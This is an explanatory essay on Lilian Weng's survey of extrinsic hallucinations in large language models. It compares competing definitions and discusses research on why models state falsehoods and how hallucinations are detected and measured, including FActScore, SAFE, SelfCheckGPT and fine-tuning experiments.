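# Lilian Weng's Survey "Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs" (July 2024)

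## The post and its definition of extrinsic hallucination

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"). Such models sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in fact. Researchers call this hallucination, and many now use the word for almost any mistake a model makes. On July 7, 2024, the AI researcher Lilian Weng published a survey, *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, on her blog Lil'Log. Weng was then a senior safety manager at OpenAI, which had listed her as Head of Safety Systems six weeks earlier when it announced the members of a new board committee on safety and security (OpenAI, 2024).

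The post is a literature review and reports no new experiments. Its 24 references date from 2021 to 2024, so the models tested in that work are now several generations old. It starts with two causes of hallucination, flawed training data and attempts to teach a model new facts late in training. It then describes detection methods, which check output against documents, compare several answers from the same model, or test whether a model's confidence tracks its accuracy. The longest part covers remedies, from looking up information before or after answering to retraining the model for accuracy. An appendix describes seven benchmarks. Weng leaves out methods that edit a model's neurons but says she may write about them later.

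Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model "learns the distribution of language in a large text corpus" (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of example questions and answers. Next, preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. One form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgments. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs of answers.

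A closed-book question must be answered from the model's memory. Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model as evidence, and abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words; at zero it always chooses the most likely one. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To grade long answers, researchers often split them into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. They then report factual precision, the share of those facts that a chosen source supports.

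### From the training data to the world

Weng wants to reserve "hallucination" for output that is "fabricated and not grounded by either the provided context or world knowledge". She divides it into two types. In-context hallucination is output that is inconsistent with source material in the prompt, such as a summary that changes a date in the article. Extrinsic hallucination is output with no grounding in the pretraining data. The rest of the post discusses only this second type.

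Weng argues that the ideal test for extrinsic hallucination would compare each output with the pretraining dataset, but the dataset is so large that finding the relevant passages and identifying conflicts for every output would be impractical. She therefore treats the dataset as a proxy for world knowledge, so the test becomes whether a claim is "factual and verifiable by external world knowledge". One can check this with an encyclopedia or a search engine, without consulting the dataset.

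The substitution matters because the corpus contains falsehoods and lacks many truths, including everything that happened after its collection. Weng acknowledges this a few paragraphs later, where she writes that data from the public Internet will include out-of-date, missing or incorrect information.

Weng sets two requirements for a model that does not hallucinate: it should be factual, and it should acknowledge when it does not know an answer. The second requirement does not follow from the proxy argument. Weng adds it as equally important, and it depends on a different standard, which is what the model has retained rather than the larger body of information in its corpus. The requirement is limited to answers the model does not know because a model that abstained on every question would never state a falsehood but would be useless.

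### The older meaning

When Weng wrote, "extrinsic" already had a different meaning in this field. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mostly covers tasks such as summarization and translation, where the model works from a source text. It defines hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to that source. A hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it.

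Ji and colleagues use the example of summarizing a news article, which reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have started. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contradicts the article, so the error is intrinsic. Adding that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic hallucination, because the article does not mention China. The addition may well be true. Ji and colleagues note that such additions can give the reader useful background, although most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source.

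Under Weng's definition, the China sentence is not an extrinsic hallucination if it is true, because it is then grounded in world knowledge, even though it is the textbook case of one under the older definition. The labels can also be reversed. Ji and colleagues observe that research on question answering mainly studied "intrinsic" hallucination, with world knowledge as the source. On that reading, a false answer to a factual question would be intrinsic, whereas Weng calls it extrinsic. Weng lists their survey first in her references but does not mention the change of meaning in the post.

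### The objection from HalluLens

The most direct challenge to Weng's substitution came nine months later from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), whose paper *HalluLens* introduces a hallucination benchmark. Three of them, including Ziwei Ji, had also worked on the 2022 survey. Like Weng, they now define extrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the training data, but they reject using world knowledge in place of that data. They argue that hallucination depends only on the material the model had access to. They treat the truth of a claim as a separate matter of factuality, which needs an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about what that authority should be. They direct this criticism at two 2023 surveys that had extended hallucination to cover conflicts with real-world facts. They do not cite Weng, but the criticism also applies to her proxy.

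Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose training data end in September 2023. A user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and the model answers that they were held in Tokyo in July and August 2021. That answer was out of date by December 2024, when they drew up the example, because Paris had since hosted the Games. They class it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data.

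Weng's definition gives a less clear result. The Tokyo answer meets her ideal standard, because the corpus supports it, but fails the test she adopts in its place, because the claim is false and any search would show that. Since the post discusses out-of-date data as a cause of hallucination, Weng would probably count the answer as an extrinsic hallucination. It is an awkward case, though, because she wanted "hallucination" to refer to fabrication, and the model fabricated nothing.

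In the other example, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, and the model describes it as well known, with a unique collection of novels. The shop does not exist and is not in the training data, so the answer is an extrinsic hallucination under both definitions. It also breaks Weng's rule about acknowledging ignorance, because the model should have abstained.

Falsehoods in the training data are a harder case for HalluLens, because Bang and colleagues accept that output is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. *HALoGEN* (2025), another study of hallucination, gives the example of a corpus that contains both accurate news articles reporting that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites claiming he was born in Kenya. A model that answers "Kenya" after training on such a corpus has hallucinated by Weng's definition but not by that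 of HalluLens. If the corpus is crawled from the web, this exemption could cover many falsehoods.

Which definition is better depends on the purpose. The HalluLens version helps developers because it separates errors that need different remedies. A model that describes Storyhouse needs to learn to abstain. Abstaining doesn't help a model with no training data on the Paris Olympics, which needs newer information, for instance through retrieval. Weng's version suits users, who want to know whether a claim is true and cannot inspect the training data. The 2022 version remains the natural one for a summary of a patient's medical record, which should not include even true information that is missing from the record.

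In practice, Weng and HalluLens are closer than the argument makes them seem. Bang and colleagues do not check answers against the models' training data either. They write their questions from Wikipedia pages, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on Wikipedia, and they grade long answers against Wikipedia alone. For questions about things that do not exist, they invent names and confirm by database or web search that nothing matches. These checks are also a proxy for the training data, though a narrower one than Weng's. They deliberately exclude live web search as evidence for grading, so that a model is not penalized for events after its training. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt both the definition and the proxy in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, where they describe Wikipedia as a proxy for the knowledge one can expect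 from pretraining.

Later papers still define the term in different ways. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data, in nearly the same words as HalluLens. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey published two months later, keeps the older sense, in which the extra content may be accurate. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, use the training-data sense but credit it to Ji and colleagues, whose survey defines the term by the source text.

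### Is checking the corpus too expensive?

Weng used a proxy because finding the relevant training text and identifying conflicts with it were too expensive. Finding the text has since become much cheaper.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that matches a model's output word for word against its entire training data. It works for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. On 98 real conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds per response. It ran on a single machine without graphics processors and used an index stored on 40 terabytes of disk.

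The search is fast because the index is sorted in advance. It lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. The program finds the longest passage that a response shares with the corpus from a given word onward by looking up where the rest of the response would fall in that order. The best match must be at one of the two neighboring entries in the index, whereas a naive search would have to scan the whole corpus. For a response of *L* tokens and a corpus of *N* tokens, the work grows with *L* log *N*, and log *N* is only about 40 even for trillions of tokens. The search engine, infini-gram, dates from early 2024, some months before Weng's post.

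After the search, OLMoTrace keeps the longest and rarest matching word sequences, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. In one demonstration, a model outputs the claim that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights the words, and the user can open the matching web page and judge its reliability.

The user still has to make that judgment. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matched documents as causes of the output or as supporting evidence for it. Because the tool looks for exact matches, it highlights a false sentence copied from a bad website but may miss a true sentence in new wording. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a grader, rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer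 code with renamed variables. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the exact match, and paraphrasing should do the same in ordinary prose.

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses the same kind of index to test whether counts of short word sequences in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens help predict which answers are hallucinations. These counts can at best indicate how common a phrase is in the corpus, not whether the corpus contradicts a particular claim.

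Identifying conflicts is closer to what *HALoGEN* describes. It traces atomic facts that models got wrong back to pretraining corpora and sorts the errors into three types. In Type A, the data contained the correct fact. In Type B, it contained the incorrect fact, or a fact that lost its meaning out of context. In Type C, it contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one, and the model overgeneralized. All three are hallucinations under Weng's test, whereas HalluLens would not count a Type B error that repeats what some document states. But the researchers already knew the claims were false when they began tracing, so their method only explains known errors.

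Weng's claim about cost doesn't apply to finding verbatim matches in a full training corpus, which now takes seconds, at least for a model with open data. Deciding whether those trillions of tokens support or contradict a claim, however it is worded, is still hard. Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't run even the verbatim search. The corpus would also be a doubtful authority on whether an answer is true, since it includes conspiracy sites.

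## Why models hallucinate: pretraining data and fine-tuning on new facts

Weng's Lil'Log post names two causes of hallucination and covers the first, flawed pretraining data, in one short paragraph. Pretraining teaches the model to give high probability to whatever the text contains, so the model may memorize the errors in Internet text along with the facts.

Memorization explains why a model repeats a common falsehood. Weng also lists missing information among the problems with the corpus, but memorization doesn't explain why a model makes up an answer when the corpus contains none, because there is no answer to memorize.

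### Errors that follow from pretraining itself

Adam Kalai and three colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech addressed this gap fourteen months later in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They proved that a well-calibrated pretrained model will state some falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take a test made up half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of random plausible falsehoods. A language model can sort them if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and his coauthors show that

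rate of false output ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, but the model generates each falsehood that passes the threshold with probability above 1/|E|. Valid statements below the threshold also lead to errors, because a calibrated model gives the statements there the right total probability, but nearly all of them are false.

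The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't infer a birthday that the text doesn't mention, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. For such facts, the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This builds on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items occurring once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the figure to about 19% with a billion training examples and perfect calibration.

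The result applies only to calibrated models, and later training can change calibration. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Rare facts don't account for every error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models have often invented titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear in several places, such as web pages, résumés and reference lists. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

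### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and his coauthors argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining does. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

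The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. The researchers had each model answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42% because some discarded answers were right. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would therefore reject this method, even though it removes two thirds of GPT-5's errors. A test that subtracts points for wrong answers would favor it. The experiment doesn't show how much weight developers give to accuracy when they choose which model to release.

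### What happens when a model learns new facts late

Weng says more about fine-tuning, where she relies on one experiment. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested several researchers' conjecture that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. They used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2. The closed-book questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from short facts in the database Wikidata.

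The researchers first had to find out which facts the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer at temperature zero and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

| Category | Definition | Example question and correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
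|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answers always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answers sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answers never correct, sampled answers sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
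| Unknown | No correct answer | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

The Unknown label was mostly accurate, since no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on other facts.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,142 examples each and varied the mix of categories. They recorded test accuracy when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data (early stopping), and again after 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer (convergence). No person, place or other item appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model had to answer the test from what it had learned in pretraining. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, which helps explain why even the best scores are below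 45%.

| Training examples | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy at convergence | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

After training on Unknown facts until convergence, the model failed on almost half of the HighlyKnown questions. Before fine-tuning, it had answered these questions correctly with greedy decoding on every prompt.

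Weng reports that MaybeKnown facts were the best training examples. Training on them gave 69.9% accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. But developers don't need to select for them, because training on the natural mix of examples did about as well with early stopping.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). At early stopping it had learned most of the Known examples in a mixed dataset but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. To measure the effect of each kind, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to results from all their mixtures after every pass:

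accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the dataset that is Known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is Unknown and learned)

Suppose a dataset is half Known and half Unknown, and at early stopping the model has learned all the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones. These make up 0.5 and 0.05 of the dataset, so the regression predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.4, or 40.1%. Once the model has learned everything, both shares are 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. The predicted drop of 3.7 points is close to the measured drop of 4.2, from 43.0% to 38.8%, but both predicted accuracies are more than two points too low.

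The harm seems to build up gradually as the model learns more Unknown examples, because a straight line fits the results well (it explains 86% of the variation). Weng's statement that the model starts to hallucinate "when it learns most of the Unknown examples" suggests a threshold instead.

### What the post leaves out

Weng concludes that the experiment shows the risk of using supervised fine-tuning to update a model's knowledge, but she omits results that make the risk look easier to manage. For each mixture, Gekhman and colleagues trained a second model on the same data without the Unknown examples. The two models scored almost the same at early stopping, and the Unknown examples did clear harm only with longer training. Stopping early or filtering out the Unknown examples therefore avoids most of the damage, though Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when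 a developer trains on many tasks whose performance peaks at different times.

They also tried keeping the Unknown questions and changing the answers to "I don't know". When half the training questions were Unknown, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and got 61.8% of those right. At convergence it answered 55.6%, with the same accuracy on the questions it answered. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers at early stopping fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. On a test that gives no credit for abstaining, the model trained to abstain would score lower, which is the incentive problem that Kalai and his coauthors describe.

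The evidence was also narrower than readers of the post might assume, because Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers. Other work supports their finding, including the FLAME study, which found that training on retrieved text lowered factuality. Weng mentions that accuracy served as a proxy for hallucination in the Gekhman study, but doesn't discuss the proxy's limitations. A model that gets a formerly Known fact wrong may still hold the fact but fail to produce it, or it may have lost the fact. Gekhman and colleagues counted both cases as hallucinations and left distinguishing them to later research.

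### Habit or interference

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know, such as where Benedict is located, can make it worse at answering other types of question, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer without any basis in what it has learned before. Their evidence is a test on seven types of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Unknown examples lowered accuracy on these by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the types in the fine-tuning data.

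Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later found evidence for a different cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the effect in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, accuracy on HighlyKnown facts kept out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned Unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained the model without the Unknown facts.

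Another experiment assigned invented places to real countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After learning a million new facts about the name-like places, the model scored 39 points lower on the real facts it had known. With the identifiers, its score fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. These results don't match the predictions of two possible explanations for the loss. A habit of baseless answering should develop equally with both kinds of name, because the model has no prior basis for either kind of answer. If the model were simply running out of room for facts, the number of new facts should matter most.

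Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference. In a simplified mathematical account, the model stores each fact by linking a vector for its subject, called a key, to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. Random identifiers overlap little with real cities, so they do little harm. To test this, the team replaced parts of the invented names with random characters and measured how similar the results were to real cities inside the model before fine-tuning. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose in step with the similarity:

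| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against a habit that applies to every question. It is weaker evidence against a habit that applies only to subjects resembling those in the training data, since that could produce the same gradient. The "I don't know" experiment is consistent with both explanations. If habit is the cause, the relabeled examples helped because they no longer rewarded baseless answers. Interference would push similar known subjects toward "I don't know", which would explain why the model abstained slightly more with longer training while its accuracy on answered questions held steady. Still, only the interference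 account includes a measurement, taken before any fine-tuning, that ranks new facts by how much harm they will do.

### Reducing the damage

Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation to teach a model new facts with less damage to what it already knows. They first train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy. They then train it on a mixture of known and new facts, adding a penalty whenever its output probabilities move away from the copy's. This reduced the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the model's weights worked much less well.

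A developer who only wants to teach a format or style can also train just the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words. When this was tested, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known facts outside the training set. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, gave almost the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned 94% of the new facts and had 78% accuracy on the known ones.

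Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions and responses. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. But the peak came partway through training. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points from the starting point with ordinary fine-tuning, so the problem may be milder in practice than the controlled experiments suggest.

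In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported that the harm from fine-tuning on new facts also depends on how those facts are distributed. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university, and taught a small model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute, such as university, concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Including some familiar people in the examples for that attribute made this drop much smaller, even with the same number of new facts.

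Dang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name in a question. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Performance fell by 17% to 19% on reasoning tasks worded like the training task, even if the meaning differed, but by 6% to 7% on tasks worded differently, even if the meaning was the same. Shared wording can't be sufficient to cause the damage, though, because Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers did almost no harm in questions of the same form. The invented people in Dang and colleagues' study all had ordinary-looking names, so interference between similar names could also have contributed.

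Dang and colleagues remedy this by adding a small amount of familiar material at the end of training. When it made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and even 5% helped. Accuracy also improved on attributes that the added material didn't cover, which suggests that much of the lost knowledge was still in the model. This bears on the question that Gekhman and colleagues had left open. The largest model Dang and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well these findings apply to the biggest current models.

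Even without such fine-tuning, models can fail to use facts they have learned. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

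## How false claims are detected and measured

A made-up date looks just like one the model learned in training, so a checker needs something to compare the answer with. Weng's Lil'Log post first covers checking answers against outside documents.

### Checking claims against outside sources

The first benchmark in this part of the post, FactualityPrompt from 2022, uses two simple measures. The first is the share of names in a model's text that don't appear in the matching Wikipedia article. The second is the share of sentences that follow from a Wikipedia sentence, as judged by another model. A false sentence can pass the first check if it names the right people. The second check treats each sentence as a single claim, even if it contains several.

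Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, used atomic facts instead. They asked three systems for short biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and set aside the responses in which a system abstained. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A second group of annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of a single response *y* is its factual precision:

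f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The first and third assumptions roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia. The second is harder to accept, because getting someone's profession wrong lowers the score no more than misdating a minor award.

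FActScore is the share of atomic facts that the source supports, though Weng mistakenly describes it as the share of sentences. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Scoring by sentence would mean counting each mixed sentence as entirely right or entirely wrong.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These scores count irrelevant facts as unsupported. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results, and the published label counts imply that it would have scored about 85% if these were excluded. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in a biography. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since they appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6%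 of its unsupported ones.

Weng writes that Min and colleagues observed that grounding a model's text in retrieved documents significantly reduces hallucination, but their paper offers little evidence for this. PerplexityAI, which uses retrieval, scored highest, but it was a separate product that may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways, and its score still fell by half as the people it wrote about became rarer. The large benefit Min and colleagues report from retrieval was for their automatic checker, which they built because human checking cost $4 per biography.

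The checker retrieves Wikipedia passages for each atomic fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true. Its reported error of less than 2 percentage points depends on choosing the right version for each system. One version came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT but was off by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. The error measure is also lenient, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Labeling every fact by coin flip would give a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score for InstructGPT. Still, both versions the researchers recommend ranked the three systems correctly.

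SAFE, a 2024 method, checks facts against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model splits an answer into facts and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. For each fact, the model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After several rounds, it decides whether the results support the fact. According to the Lil'Log post, SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of facts, was right in 76% of the disagreements and cost a twentieth as much as the annotators. If the 76% holds for all disagreements, SAFE was right and the humans wrong on about 21% of the facts, and the reverse was true on about 7%. A related tool, FacTool, applies the same approach to code by running test cases instead of searches.

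### Rewarding answers that say enough

Factual precision has a loophole, which Min and colleagues acknowledge: a model can raise its score by saying less. The developers of SAFE therefore scored models with F1@K, which also rewards length. They tested it on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers. If an answer contains S supported and U unsupported facts, then

precision = S / (S + U)

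recall@K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

K is the number of supported facts an answer needs to earn full marks for length. The table compares a long answer that has some errors with a short answer that has none.

| Answer | Precision | Recall@64 | F1@64 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 supported facts, 10 unsupported | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
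| 8 supported facts, none unsupported | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The long answer scores much higher when K is 64, but the short one scores higher when K is 8. Setting K therefore means judging how much a reader wants to know.

Weng describes recall as the share of all relevant facts that an answer provides. Nobody has a list of those facts, so F1@K uses K as their number and counts any supported fact toward it. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. F1@K would also miss that gap if the answer contained enough other supported facts.

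The HalluLens benchmark scores long answers with F1@32. Bang and colleagues found that two Anthropic models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, both scored 58.5%. Haiku was more precise (65% against 57%), but Sonnet provided more supported facts. GPT-4o scored 75.8%, with higher precision and more supported facts than either.

### Checking a model against itself

Checks of this kind need a source that covers the claim. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed a method that needs only the model's own output. They reasoned that if a model has learned about a person, its answers about that person should agree with one another, whereas invented details should vary.

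SelfCheckGPT tests five ways of measuring whether a model's passage agrees with other passages it writes from the same prompt, and Weng reports that prompting worked best. The model first writes a passage at temperature 0, then 20 more at temperature 1. For each sentence in the first passage, a language model judges whether each of the 20 supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. A sentence with 14 "no" answers, 5 "yes" and 1 unclear scores (14 + 0.5) / 20 = 0.725, which suggests that it is false.

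For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 73% of their 1,908 sentences to be partly or wholly inaccurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most of the target sentences and raises few false alarms. A random detector's score equals the share of target sentences in the data, so each result needs to be compared with its own baseline.

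| Sentences to detect | Random | GPT-3's own word probabilities | SelfCheckGPT | Same prompt with a Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 73.0 | 83.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Accurate | 27.0 | 54.0 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Seriously inaccurate, in passages that are not entirely invented | 29.7 | 38.9 | 53.2 | 65.3 |

The 93.4 is only 20.4 points above the baseline of 73.0. The last row is closer to ordinary use, where a reader wants to find the false sentences in a partly accurate text. SelfCheckGPT scores well above chance on that row, but using one paragraph from Wikipedia instead of the 20 samples raises the score by 12 points.

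The method also takes a lot of computation. A typical passage had eight sentences, so checking it took 160 judgments on top of generating the 20 extra passages. Using four extra passages instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

A more basic limit of SelfCheckGPT is that it measures consistency rather than accuracy. A model that has learned the false claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis may repeat it in all 20 samples, and the sentence then scores 0. Such errors are common. When Kalai and his coauthors made GPT-5 withhold answers that differed between two attempts, about a third of its wrong answers remained. SelfCheckGPT can also flag true statements, because it counts a correct detail as unsupported if the other samples omit it.

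Agrawal and colleagues (2023) checked suspicious references by asking the model several times who wrote the work. According to Lil'Log, this worked better than asking whether the work exists. A model can easily answer "yes" every time about an invented paper, but it is less likely to invent the same authors every time.

### Testing whether models know what they don't know

Weng's second requirement is that a model acknowledge when it doesn't know an answer. Her post presents two benchmarks for this, TruthfulQA and SelfAware, but neither tests it directly.

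TruthfulQA (2021) contains 817 questions on 38 topics, written to elicit popular misconceptions. When asked, for example, whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a refusal also counts as truthful. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans. Larger models did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions. Because most of the questions have known answers, the benchmark mainly measures whether a model repeats false beliefs, which HalluLens would not class as hallucination when they come from the training data.

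SelfAware (2023) mixes 2,337 answerable questions with 1,032 that have no definite answer, for instance because scientists disagree or the question is a matter of taste. The model has to tell the two kinds apart, and larger models did so more accurately. But a model that learns to recognize questions nobody can answer, such as philosophical ones, could still make up an answer to a question that only the model cannot answer, such as the date of someone's birthday.

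HalluLens's test with invented names comes closer to meeting Weng's requirement. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and counted how often each model treated them as real. The rate was 7% for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, 42% for GPT-4o and 86% for the small Mistral 7B. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the invented species and medicines but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products.

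Another approach uses the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose results Weng summarizes, measured the probability that a model gave to each lettered option in multiple-choice questions. These probabilities were well calibrated, and more so in larger models. RLHF made the calibration poor, but raising the temperature improved it. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the options, so the improvement suggests that RLHF had made the model overconfident. This is a problem for users because developers commonly apply RLHF or similar training before release. The results also cover only choices among a few visible options, which are easier to calibrate than a page of free text.

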